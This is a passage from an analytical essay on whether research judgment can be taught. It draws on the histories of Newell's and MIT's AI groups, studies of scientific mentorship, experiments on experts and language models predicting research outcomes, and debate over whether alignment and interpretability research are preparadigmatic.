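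Newell thought the main trouble was that people can do the same task by different methods, and an experimenter who averages over the methods may see a pattern that no individual showed. Suppose ten people each learn a fact all at once, but each on a different trial, from the first to the tenth. The average score rises by 10 percentage points per trial, so learning looks gradual although it was sudden for everyone. Luria and Delbrück had decided between two opposing hypotheses with an experiment in 1943, but they were studying bacteria, which can't choose among methods as people can.

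Newell suggested three ways to choose problems whose answers would build on one another:

- Build a model complete enough to carry out the whole experimental task.
- Choose one complex task, such as chess, and make every study contribute to explaining it.
- Write a single program that can perform many different tasks.

He was much happier about AI, where he thought newer programs did everything their predecessors had done and more. He called Winograd's program a genuine advance. It was, but researchers found it hard to build on, partly because they had trouble examining one another's programs. In June 1972 Carnegie held a workshop where psychologists could use seven such programs, including SHRDLU. In their report, reprinted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Mind Matters* (1992), the organisers complained that scientists were communicating poorly about such large, complex programs. By the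 organisers' count, the seven were written in six and a half languages, and most of the programming effort went into hiding the differences from the visitors. By contrast, a phage worker could check a colleague's result with little more than the right strains and some dishes.

### Choosing a problem for a career

Newell returned to the choice of problems in a December 1991 talk called "Desires and Diversions," seven months before he died. Martin (2022), in *Scientific Styles*, transcribes the part in which Newell described several ways to live as a scientist. Some researchers keep moving to whichever area has just opened up. The biologist Werner Reichardt chose a new idea about every five years, after looking at the state of the science. Others want an interesting problem to work on each day, and a less happy group takes "a random walk among the publishable materials." Newell was among those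 who pursue one ultimate question, in his case the nature of the human mind.

This style lets a researcher judge each new project by whether it helps with the question. Newell did not follow it strictly. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of him, he confessed to four or five substantial diversions, including work on computer hardware, and almost all of them led to major results.

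Newell had less to offer a student who did not yet have a question. One of his slides said, "The scientific problem chooses you, you don't choose it." Like Crick's gossip test, this maxim does not help a student judge whether a problem is soluble. Newell himself had wanted to be a forest ranger at 17 and an organisational scientist at 27, and he dated his real start to a Friday afternoon in November 1954. His other examples of the single-question style were Simon and Raj Reddy, an expert on speech recognition. All three were very successful, but they may not be representative, because people who spent their lives on a question that went nowhere are seldom invited to give such talks.

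In practice, Newell chose much of what his students worked on. From the early 1980s he followed his own third suggestion and built *Soar*, a single system meant to perform and learn many kinds of task. His students' recollections in *Mind Matters* show how he brought people into the project. Richard Lewis arrived in 1987 with some experience of computer graphics and a plan for using it. Newell promptly discarded the plan and set him to work on how people understand language, then spent five years teaching him about science. Lewis learned that meetings went well when he brought raw data. David Steier recalled that Newell met him for an hour or two every day for two months during a crisis in his thesis.

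These are tributes to a man who had just died, so the praise is unsurprising. But Steier also admitted that Newell's enthusiasm had kept him from seriously considering very different styles of research. Another student, Thad Polk, left to study the brain, and Newell encouraged him, so Newell evidently did not insist that his students do research like his own.

### Money without much supervision

Such long apprenticeships needed patient funders. From the early 1960s, the main one was the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which gave large grants to a few laboratories and mostly let their leaders decide how to use them. Philip Agre, a student at MIT's AI laboratory until 1988, writes in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997) that ARPA and the other military agencies gave researchers remarkably little detailed direction for more than twenty years. A foundation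 that supported military research paid for his first five years at the laboratory, and he spent many months at MIT reading philosophy and literary theory. He recalls that the laboratory let students pursue very odd ideas as long as people considered them smart.

Students could therefore abandon a bad topic without losing their income, and could spend years building something that might not work. But this freedom didn't help them tell which topics were bad. ARPA helped with that by holding regular meetings at which the heads of its laboratories criticised one another's work, and in the late 1960s it began holding meetings for their graduate students as well. Alan Kay, then a student at Utah, went to one in Illinois in 1968 and saw an early flat-panel display about an inch across. He started calculating when a whole computer would fit behind a larger display. He could hardly have got that problem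 from his own department, because nobody there had the display.

Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which opened in 1970, took on many of these people and habits. Robert Taylor, who had run ARPA's computing office, hired researchers he knew from its laboratories. Once a week, one of them presented an idea and the rest tried to demolish it. When an argument became heated, Taylor asked each side to explain the other's position to the other's satisfaction. PARC's researchers built computers that were much too expensive to sell, expecting them to be cheap in ten years. They used these computers for their daily work, so they quickly found out which ideas were irritating in practice. This was a great advantage over AI research, where programs, such as one that discussed toy blocks, usually weren't useful for daily work. Because Taylor had picked people whose work he had followed for years,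 PARC is better evidence about how to use research taste than about how to teach it.

Funding became harder to get after the Mansfield Amendment, when ARPA began to ask for results. In *Comments on "The State of Technology in Artificial Intelligence"* (1977), McCarthy complained that funders had once remembered how rare breakthroughs are, but now "three breakthroughs per year per project is the norm." He thought this expectation had changed which problems researchers chose. Each project tried to build a complete system, with an English-language interface and a component that explained its answers, which improved the demonstrations but made the work more superficial. He estimated that only 5% of the field was theoretical and wanted about 20%. He also thought researchers had dropped chess, theorem proving and learning while there was still more to discover from them.

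Agre remembered an indulgent funder, while McCarthy remembered an impatient one. Both may be right, because McCarthy had to justify his laboratory's grants, and people like him partly protected students like Agre from that pressure. But students who never saw a grant proposal could still pick up a supervisor's preference for problems that made good demonstrations.

### What the students told each other

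David Chapman (1988) edited *How to do Research At the MIT AI Lab*, a guide for newcomers that he and many other current and former students wrote. They described it as a way of avoiding their theses. The guide is unusually good evidence about the laboratory's training, because its writers had recently been through it and had no need to make the laboratory look wise.

The students named taste as a very important ingredient of success and defined it as the ability to tell important ideas from superficially appealing ones. They gave it one sentence, with no instructions for developing it. They began the section on research methodology by noting that it was weak and asking for contributions. They wrote that AI methodology was "a jumbled mess" and that its schools waged religious wars against each other. AI had borrowed most of its standards from other fields. A mathematician wanted a theorem,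 an engineer wanted a device that worked reliably, a psychologist wanted a repeatable experiment, and a philosopher wanted a rigorous argument. The students advised learning to meet all of these standards while distrusting each of them.

"How to Do Research at the MIT AI Lab" acknowledged that the field had no generally accepted standards of progress. Without them, a student's opinion of his own work might swing between "greatest story ever told" and "vacuous, redundant, and incoherent." Only a small fraction of people who began doctorates in AI finished them, and most of those who left MIT did so out of frustration with their theses. About half the students in the laboratory saw a psychotherapist at some point.

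The guide is much more concrete about how to choose a topic. A student should start from something he cares about deeply, and also make sure the work answers questions other researchers are asking. He should then narrow the topic. If the vision would take fifty years, he should ask which part of it would take ten, and which part of that would take one. The students warned that solving the problem was often easier than working out exactly what it was. The ideal thesis had a central part that the student was fairly sure he could finish and that his supervisor agreed would earn the degree. He could also plan riskier extensions to it that would make the thesis more exciting if they worked.

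This is good advice for a field with slow feedback. A student who follows it gets a result even if he has misjudged the exciting part, and he learns something about his judgment from each extension. The same is true of the advice to try a simplified version of the problem first and to work through concrete examples before inventing a general theory. New students could also practise on other people's problems (exemplars, in Kuhn's terms) by spending a few days writing a stripped-down version of a standard program, such as a planner. The students thought this was the only way to understand when such a program was useful.

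The students also recommended agreeing with the supervisor on an *end-test*, such as a set of examples that the finished program must handle. This protects a student from a supervisor who keeps asking for more and from his own tendency to wander, but it is a weaker test of whether the idea is good. The students admitted that many famous AI programs had worked only on the three examples in the author's thesis. A program that can handle half of the cases people care about will pass a test of three randomly chosen cases one time in eight (0.5³ = 0.125), but it may pass every time if its author chooses the cases. A student who wanted to know how widely his method worked would have needed someone else to choose some of the examples.

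Much of the remaining advice is about getting other people's opinions. Important ideas circulated in drafts, through what the students called the Secret Paper Passing Network, and might not reach a journal for three years. The students told newcomers to join by sharing copies of papers they liked and circulating drafts of their own. They also warned against depending on one supervisor, since a student and supervisor can easily convince each other that they are making progress. Some supervisors reliably suggested safe but dull topics. Others suggested dozens of ideas, of which perhaps one in ten might lead to ground-breaking work, and left the choice to the student, who already needed good taste to make it well.

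### Names and habits of thought

Students had complained about standards before. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) attacked several of the field's habits when he was himself finishing at MIT. His best-known target was *wishful mnemonics*. A programmer who names the main part of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show. McDermott suggested that the programmer name it G0034 instead and see whether he could still persuade anyone that it understood something. McDermott also criticized the name General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon had given to a program at Carnegie.

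McDermott also disliked theses that described a program the author intended to write as if it already existed. Such a thesis may lead the next student to avoid an unsolved problem because it seems to be taken. He wanted more reports of failures that explained the reasons for them. A beginner could learn a lot from those, because successful theses rarely explain which other approaches the author tried. In a post also called *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Paine (2009) summarises McDermott's diagnosis that a hacker culture, combined with the need to explore weird ideas, had crippled the field's self-discipline. McDermott softened the attack at the end by saying that most AI researchers were responsible people and that other fields would probably look just as bad.

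Agre thought the problem went deeper than careless naming. In *Computation and Human Experience* he traces the word "plan" to a 1960 book by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. They defined a Plan as any hierarchical process that controls the order of a series of operations, said it was essentially a computer program, and also used the word for a rough sketch of what to do. AI researchers inherited all these meanings, so denying that people run programs in their heads sounded like denying that their behaviour has any order.

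Agre says that this kind of training made it very hard for him to find a thesis topic. He spent several years trying to do something original, but every subject seemed to lead back to a few methods that other people had already worked out. When he studied how a program might learn a concept from examples, he kept arriving at the idea that all the possible definitions form a network, and that learning means moving up towards more general definitions or down towards more specific ones. For example, the narrowest description that covers both a large red cube and a small red cube is "red cube," and adding a red pyramid broadens it to "red object." The idea seemed inescapable to him, and he saw only later that it followed from assumptions he had never examined, such as the assumption that a concept is a list of features.

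Philip Agre couldn't look for other ideas outside AI because he read everything as a description of a mechanism. He broke this habit by filling notebooks with detailed accounts of ordinary activities, such as washing the dishes, and noticing how little planning they involved. He and Chapman then developed Pengi, a program that played a video game by constantly deciding what to do next instead of following a plan. But he came to think they had kept some of AI's old assumptions, because Pengi had no body and saw the whole game from above, so anything on the screen might matter at any moment.

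This is one person's memory, and Agre wrote it after leaving AI. He might have struggled to find a topic in any field. Rodney Brooks and others with conventional training in AI were moving in a similar direction around the same time, so the training did not stop everyone from thinking of alternatives. Masis (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, doubts that anyone could program the philosophy Agre admired, but credits Agre with exposing assumptions the field had not noticed.

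More worryingly, Agre recalls often being told not to criticise other people's work unless he could show that his own program did better on the same problem. This rule follows naturally from judging work by running programs, and it probably prevented some idle complaints. But nobody can compare programs that do different things, and a critic who thinks the problem is badly chosen has no program to offer. Agre's fellow students would have heard fewer reasons for doubt than Delbrück's students, who heard doubts about almost everything and could learn from the reasons. Agre names Newell and Simon's group as the main exception, because they accepted that evidence about people could show their claims to be false.

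### Bad training or slow computers?

The harshest outside criticism came in 1973 from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, in a report for the British government's Science Research Council. He accepted that computers were useful for automation and for studying the brain, but he was much less impressed by the work on general-purpose robots and problem solving that was supposed to connect the two. He said no part of AI had produced the major impact its founders had promised. He thought researchers had repeatedly underestimated the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as problems get larger.

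Suppose a program has ten choices at every step and can check a million sequences a second. It can search every sequence of ten steps in under three hours, but fifteen steps would take about 32 years. A computer a thousand times as fast could search only three more steps in the same time. If Lighthill was right, methods that worked on a table of blocks would fail in a real room, and waiting for faster computers would not help much.

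Donald Michie, who led robot research at Edinburgh, answered Lighthill with a list of programs that worked, including Winograd's. This did not really meet the objection, since Lighthill doubted that such methods would work outside a small, artificial setting. McCarthy gave a better reply, pointing out that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that finding ways around it was a large part of their subject. He also thought Lighthill had left out the main reason for doing AI, which was to study problem solving itself, whether in people or machines. But he wrote that too much of the field had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining what made it possible.

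Slow computers can excuse some of this. Minsky and Papert's students worked with blocks partly because computers could barely process a picture of anything else. They also could not have discovered the approach that eventually worked best, training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data. By a common rule of thumb, training a network takes about six operations per adjustable number for each word of text. A network with a billion adjustable numbers, which is small today, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations to train on 20 billion words. A large laboratory computer in 1970 did perhaps half a million operations a second, so training would have taken nearly eight million years. The Dartmouth organisers were wrong to think that computing power was not the major obstacle, at least for this approach.

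Teachers influenced how many people worked on neural networks. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal had listed them among its topics, but in 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book proving that the simplest kind could not learn certain patterns, and many students avoided the subject as a result. This was sensible for a student who needed to finish a thesis in 1970, but worse for the field, which needed a few people to keep improving the training methods until computers were powerful enough to use them.

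Other faults had little to do with the machines. Researchers could have given procedures honest names, reported failures and let colleagues choose the test cases without faster computers. Carnegie's students had computers similar to MIT's, yet they checked their programs against evidence they had not invented. Agre had a much better machine than Winograd but found it harder to choose a topic. The faults came from what teachers praised and what students saw in successful theses, so teachers could have corrected them at the time.

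The work on block drawings shows that students could do lasting research in a toy world on a slow computer. Waltz finished his thesis within about two years of Winograd's, in the same laboratory. Programmers still use Waltz's method of deleting possibilities that conflict with their neighbours, for example to draw up timetables, while hardly anyone reused Winograd's program, SHRDLU. Winograd had taken on a far harder problem, which partly explains the difference. But Waltz could also build on a clear explanation of why corners help, which is that only 18 of 208 conceivable ways to label them are physically possible. Other people could apply that explanation without running his program.

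## Does measured evidence show that research judgment can be taught?

Delbrück, McCulloch and Newell all attracted students who might have done well anywhere, so histories of their groups can't separate good teaching from good recruitment. Studies of thousands of scientific careers have the same problem, though researchers have tried to correct for it in some of them. A few recent experiments test the more basic question of whether experienced researchers can tell good ideas from bad ones before anyone has tried them.

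### Laureates who trained laureates

For *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman traced the careers of American scientists who won Nobel Prizes from 1907 to 1972, and interviewed 41 of the 56 laureates then living in the United States. Of 92 laureates, 48 had worked under another laureate as students or junior colleagues. They told her they had learned standards more than facts from these masters. A Belgian scientist interviewed by Web of Stories didn't think this pattern was a coincidence. He compared research to a medieval craft that people learn from a master, but could not say what the craft consisted of.

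The pattern is far too strong to be a coincidence, but it could arise even if the students learned nothing from their teachers. *Social stratification in science*, a study of elite British scientists, discusses Zuckerman's own account of "bilateral associative selection," in which masters and would-be apprentices choose each other. Suppose that an able student has a 10% chance of winning a major prize and any other student has a 1% chance, whoever teaches them. If half of a famous scientist's students are able, 5.5% of all his students will win. If a tenth of the students elsewhere are able, 1.9% of all those students will win. Selection alone would then make the famous scientist's students nearly three times as likely to win.

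Zuckerman's interviews can't rule this out. A laureate doesn't know how he would have done with a different teacher, and the interviews left out people who learned the same standards from the same masters but achieved little.

Prizes also partly measure reputation. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton drew on the same interviews, in which laureates repeatedly told Zuckerman that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. One thought that junior researchers who went on to do good work often gained acceptance because they had once published with someone famous. A famous mentor might therefore improve a student's chance of a prize without improving the student's choice of problems. Prize committees also miss excellent work. Merton names Oswald Avery, who had worked on DNA while most biologists were looking elsewhere, as one of the scientists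 who equalled the laureates but never won.

### Comparing one mentor with another

Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They measured success by the number of students each mathematician later trained. This is an odd measure, but mathematicians who trained more students also tended to publish more papers and to be members of the US National Academy of Sciences. The researchers then compared the real records of who trained whom with randomized versions that kept each mathematician's graduation date and number of students but shuffled who had studied under whom.

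Mathematicians whose mentors trained fewer than three students went on to train 37% more students than expected. When a mentor trained at least ten, students from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29% more students than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer.

If mentors simply passed on a skill that grew with experience, their late students should have done at least as well as their early ones. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that prolific mentors may spend less effort on each student as they get older, or that students who want to train many people themselves may seek out such mentors early in the mentors' careers. The first explanation would be an effect of teaching and the second an effect of selection, and shuffling the family tree can't distinguish them. The data also don't measure whether any of these mathematicians chose good problems.

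Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, addressed selection more directly. Their data covered 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who had published more than a million papers. They grouped mentors who matched on 11 visible features, including discipline, citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. For that mentor, they counted only students who graduated before the prize. Students presumably could not have known who would win, so all the mentors in a group should have attracted students of similar ability.

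The students of future prizewinners did better, but the size of the difference depends on the method:

| Student's later success | Raw ratio | Ratio after matching and adjustment | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.5–2.9 |
| Elected to the National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.0–2.0 |
| Both, and in the top quarter for citations | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.0–2.3 |

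The intervals are calculated from the standard errors that Ma and colleagues report. Ma and colleagues summarise their findings as a two- to fourfold rise, which is larger than most of their adjusted estimates. But they adjusted for the students' own citations and number of coauthors. A good mentor may have increased both, so the adjustment could hide part of a real effect.

The matching seems to have worked fairly well. Both sets of students found first jobs at similarly ranked universities, and IQ scores, available for a sample of them, did not differ significantly. For about ten years after graduating, the students of future prizewinners received fewer citations, 28 a year against 37 for the others, but then they overtook them. One would expect this if their mentors had taught them to choose problems that take a long time to yield results.

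We would also expect this result if students who already liked such problems had sought out those mentors. A student who visits two laboratories can see which one is working on the more interesting question, even if their heads have identical citation counts. Matching on public records can't correct for differences that a perceptive student notices years before a prize committee does, and such a student already has some research taste.

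The mentor's later fame might also have helped the students. Ma and colleagues tested this by looking only at those who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize, and the raw ratios hardly changed. That makes fame a less likely explanation, although those students could still have won their own prizes after their mentors became influential.

Students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. A blog post, *What does a great mentor actually give you?* (2026), concludes that the usual advice to do what a great mentor does is "close to backwards." The finding fits the idea that good mentors teach judgment that students can use on new subjects. But part of it may be due to career length, which the main analysis did not adjust for. A student who writes five papers with his supervisor and then leaves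 research has written 100% of his papers with him. If he stays and writes 95 more without him, the share falls to 5%, and he also has decades in which to win a prize. The most able students may also be the most willing to leave a mentor's topic, in which case a weaker student who copied them might do worse.

Ma and colleagues think the future prizewinners passed on tacit knowledge, including how to select problems, but they say researchers still need to measure it directly. According to Kellogg Insight, Brian Uzzi worried that remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic would harm students because mentors pass on such knowledge best face to face. Researchers could use the lockdowns to test this, since they separated students from good and bad mentors alike, but the lockdowns also closed laboratories, which may have harmed students too.

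Other studies of academic family trees have found suggestive patterns, but with similar problems. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) analysed 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical fields, and found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more to the researchers' success than doctoral supervisors. This may be because people learn judgment best once they know their subject. But postdoctoral mentors can also pick good researchers more easily, because their applicants have already finished a thesis.

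*A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields and found that doctoral students with several supervisors later trained more students than those with one. Students whose supervisors had very different expertise were more likely to train many students, but also more likely to train none. A second supervisor may well correct the first one's biases, though promising students may also find it easier to get a second supervisor.

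### When people can trust intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition. Kahneman had documented experts' mistakes, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other people who make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that developing reliable intuition requires an environment regular enough for the available clues to predict what will happen, and enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those clues. Chess meets both conditions, but long-range political forecasting meets them poorly, even when forecasters feel confident.

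A researcher can therefore have excellent intuition about experiments, which give quick feedback, but poor intuition about which problems to choose, where feedback is slow. That slow feedback is also harder to interpret, because work on a good problem can fail through bad luck or clumsiness. Researchers get no feedback at all on most of the problems they reject. If Dulbecco had believed the people who told him animal viruses would not form plaques, those people might have gone on thinking their judgment was sound.

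It's less clear how regular the environment is. Experience should help in a mature field, where problems that resemble solved ones tend to be solvable. But that resemblance may mislead researchers in a field without a settled paradigm, as it perhaps misled Delbrück when he moved from phage to *Phycomyces*.

Even in a regular environment, a researcher would need many results to find out whether he had any taste. Suppose half of all ideas are good, and he correctly predicts whether an idea is good 60% of the time. He would need about 150 finished projects to have an 80% chance of distinguishing his record from guesswork at the usual 5% significance threshold, which would take 50 years at three projects a year. So over an ordinary career, neither he nor his students could be sure from his results that he was worth imitating.

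Teaching is easier when a problem has a known answer and pupils can learn within hours whether they found it, as in mathematics competitions. Calaway finds that mathematics teachers who organise clubs and competitions can identify and foster exceptional pupils, who go on to win honours and attend selective universities. This is good evidence that mentors can develop talent, but it does not show that they can teach pupils to choose problems, because someone else chooses the competition problems.

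### Can experts tell which ideas will work?

Peer reviewers have an easier task than a mentor judging an untested idea, because they can read the results, but they still disagree a lot. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, sent some submissions to two separate committees, as they had in 2014. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues quote an agreement rate of 75.8% for 2021.

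Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because most submissions are rejected. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of them. With the same acceptance rate and 75.8% agreement, each committee would reject nearly half of the papers the other accepted. The committees may have agreed about the best and worst papers and disagreed about those in the middle. Even so, a student who judged his taste by a single rejection would often draw the wrong conclusion.

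Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested judgments of ideas before anyone had carried them out. They started with 43 ideas for better ways to prompt language models, 19 by human experts and 24 by a language model. They then recruited 43 researchers, who chose a topic but received an idea from it at random, without knowing where it came from. Each spent about 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. Expert reviewers, who also did not know the source, scored the papers on scales that matched those used earlier for the bare ideas:

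| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas clearly higher than the human ideas before anyone had tried them, but the AI ideas' scores fell much further afterwards. They ended up below the human ideas, although with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. Reviewers who saw only the ideas had often assumed that the method would work. One was excited by a plan to have native speakers judge a model's cultural awareness. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer of the finished paper called this a weakness.

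The more important result for teaching is that early scores predicted later ones poorly. The correlation between early and later overall scores was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so ideas that seemed more exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting later. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.16 means that the higher-rated of two ideas turns out better about 55% of the time. A mentor's quick rating is the same kind of judgment. If such ratings are right only 55% of the time, 100 of them provide less information than one finished project whose result is certain.

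These correlations are very uncertain. With 19 human ideas, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The final scores are still reviewers' opinions, which are noisy and would weaken any correlation. All the ideas were also meant to be feasible within three months, so the study couldn't test whether reviewers can spot a hopeless five-year project. Si and colleagues handled selection better than the mentor studies, because nobody could pick the best idea for themselves. But 23 of the 66 people who signed up didn't finish, mostly for personal reasons.

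Wen and colleagues asked experts a narrower question with a definite answer. Each expert read descriptions of two methods from the same published paper and predicted which had scored higher on most of a set of standard tests. The 25 experts, all in language processing, worked in groups of five on topics they knew and spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than a coin toss. Even the best expert on each topic, picked after the results were known, averaged only 60%.

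The experts did not share a strong but mistaken opinion, either. On average, an individual agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time. Wen and colleagues compare this with the agreement at NeurIPS, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time, because each person's own toss counts toward the majority. However, experts were often misled when the more mathematical of two methods was the worse one, and students who learned from them might pick up the same bias.

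The experts' poor score doesn't show that their experience was worthless. With 45 pairs, their true accuracy could be as high as 63%. The pairs were also unusually difficult, and all came from published papers, so someone had already thought both methods worth testing. Experts might do much better at rejecting the bad ideas that never get that far.

### What a machine learned from 6,000 results

Wen and colleagues also trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons. Before training, it was right about 52% of the time on 1,585 newer pairs, even when it could look up related papers. After training, it was right 77% of the time on the newer pairs and 64.4% of the time on the experts' 45 pairs.

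This is probably the best evidence that someone can learn this part of research taste. It suggests that AI experiments meet Kahneman and Klein's condition of regularity, at least over a year or two, and that the experts lacked feedback. A researcher who finished three projects a year would need 2,000 years to see as many results as the model did.

The model might have scored well just by guessing which method was new, since papers usually report that their new method beats older ones. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, and that adding famous laboratories' names to the losing ideas did not make the model more likely to pick them. They also tested it on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, where it was right 63.6% of the time. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

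When Wen and colleagues trained the model on its own written reasoning instead of on outcomes alone, its accuracy stayed around 48%. They describe the successful version as a black box, so it can't teach people what it learned. Its skill resembles the tacit knowledge that Polanyi described, except that an apprentice can't work alongside the model and ask why it rated an idea poorly.

People might still learn in the same way, by reading hundreds of pairs of published methods with the results hidden, predicting the winner of each, and immediately seeing the answer. A student would get far more feedback from this than from his own projects. Wen and colleagues didn't let their experts practise, so their experiment doesn't show whether this would work. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar collection of pairs, drawn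 from public leaderboards and used to train much smaller models. The collection records the winner on each test separately, so a student could also learn that a method may suit one task and not another.

Such practice would cover only a small part of choosing a problem. A student who can predict which of two methods will score higher may still not know whether the score is worth improving. A phage researcher trained this way might have become very good at predicting the results of experiments on the seven treaty phages and still had no reason to study lysogeny.

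### Do courses help?

Cold Spring Harbor still trains newcomers to young fields. In *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course*, Haynes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) describe a two-week course, started in 2013, on engineering new functions into cells. They say that the field, unlike yeast genetics, had no well-established techniques and concepts to build on. The 16 students spend the first week learning methods. In the second, they choose two short projects from a list that the instructors bring from their own laboratories.

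In one exercise, students get a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) that makes bacteria glow green. They can add up to five short DNA strands of their own design, and have three or four days to make the bacteria glow as brightly as possible. This is good training in experimental design, because the feedback is quick and everyone can compare results. Other experiments work without living cells and give results in hours. But the instructors decide which problems are on offer, and a bad choice takes up only a few days of a student's time.

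By 2024, 16 of the course's 143 alumni had become academic faculty and 43 had taken jobs in industrial biotechnology. Haynes and colleagues suggest that the course makes people more competitive for selective positions, but they acknowledge that alumni may have stayed in the field because they were already interested in it. The instructors usually admit people whose careers are well under way, and Haynes and colleagues do not compare alumni with similar people who did not attend. The alumni figures for the old phage course have the same weakness.

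The course's projects are more relevant to research taste than the jobs. Instructors combined gene-editing tools with cell-free experiments there for the first time, which led to a publication. A topic from the 2015 course led one student to a new method for detecting contaminants in water. A course can evidently introduce people to good problems. However, the course's own instructors chose which successes to report, and they don't say how many other projects were unsuccessful.

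A course that teaches problem choice directly, like the one Michael Fischbach gives at Stanford, would be a better subject for a test. If more qualified people applied than it could take, the organisers could admit some of them by lottery, which would remove the selection bias that affects every study of mentors. After the course, the applicants who got places and those who didn't could predict the results of the same unpublished experiments. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60%, each group would need to make about 400 predictions, or 20 each from 20 people if they didn't differ much in skill. The organisers could compare the groups' accuracy within months, but they would have to wait several years to find out whether the students had also chosen better problems for themselves. Someone who hadn't taught the students would then need to judge their choices.

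## Is alignment research in the same position as these fields were?

An outside judge of students' choices would have to know what a good alignment problem looks like, and alignment researchers disagree about that. They often explain this disagreement by calling their field preparadigmatic, though they disagree about that label too. The label matters for teaching because a field with a paradigm can give its students solved problems to imitate.

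### The dispute over the word

The most direct challenge concerns *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of neural networks by finding the internal parts and computations that produce their behaviour. Lee Sharkey, who works on it, argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that it never lacked a paradigm, because it inherited one from neuroscience and from older research on networks of simple units. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that make an artificial neuron respond most strongly, much as Lettvin's group did with frogs. They also switch off part of a network to see what goes wrong, as neuroscientists do by burning or cooling pieces of brain. Both fields accept the discovery of a neuron that responds to a particular person, such as the human neuron for Jennifer Aniston and the artificial one for Donald Trump.

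Sharkey divides the field's history into two waves. In the first, from about 2012, many people doubted that networks contained any understandable structure, so finding any was a contribution. The second began in 2022 with new tools for extracting *features*, the concepts a network supposedly represents. By 2025 he thought this second wave had entered a crisis in Kuhn's sense. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature, and the tools found different ones depending on how many they were set to look for. He proposed taking apart a network's connections instead of its activity, though he admitted that his methods did not yet work well enough on large networks to prove him right.

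TsviBT, a writer on LessWrong, replied by asking what else to call a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter, and suggested "pre-good-relevant-paradigm." Another commenter thought it was enough to say that the field lacks good paradigms. Sharkey and these commenters disagree less than it seems, since he calls the inheritance unfortunate and says that computational neuroscience hasn't made a huge amount of progress.

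The distinction still matters to a newcomer, because someone can learn an inherited method thoroughly and have no reason to think it will work. Neuroscientists once tried their standard methods on a simulated computer chip whose design people understand completely. They removed transistors one at a time and found some that only one video game needed to run, but they learned almost nothing from this about how the chip computes.

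John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, told newcomers that because the field has no shared framework, they should expect to spend a lot of effort explaining their concepts, tools and strategy. Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thought this got Kuhn backwards, because paradigms win by solving problems that people in rival camps already consider acute. In his view, newcomers should find out which problems several very different groups of researchers think are important, and then take their own approach to one of them.

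The history of the older fields mostly supports Kwa's advice. Franklin won over electricians by explaining the Leyden jar, which they all wanted to understand. The Macy group spent seven years explaining their concepts to one another and fragmented. But Kwa conceded that a researcher must first develop an approach far enough to solve something. His advice also depends on the rival camps being able to recognise a solution.

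Adam Shimi, who has applied the philosophy of science to alignment, warned against choosing a paradigm too early. He wanted to separate two questions that big proposals usually answer together: what future AI systems will be like, and what it would mean for them to behave well. He thought it was too soon to settle on one answer to either question, and that researchers should compare several. One reader complained that this was too abstract and asked what anyone should do differently. Shimi answered that separating the questions shows where proposals really conflict. For example, two researchers might both want an AI that follows instructions, but one imagines something like today's chatbots and the other imagines a system that invents its own long-term plans. They could dismiss each other's work for years even though they agree about what good behaviour is.

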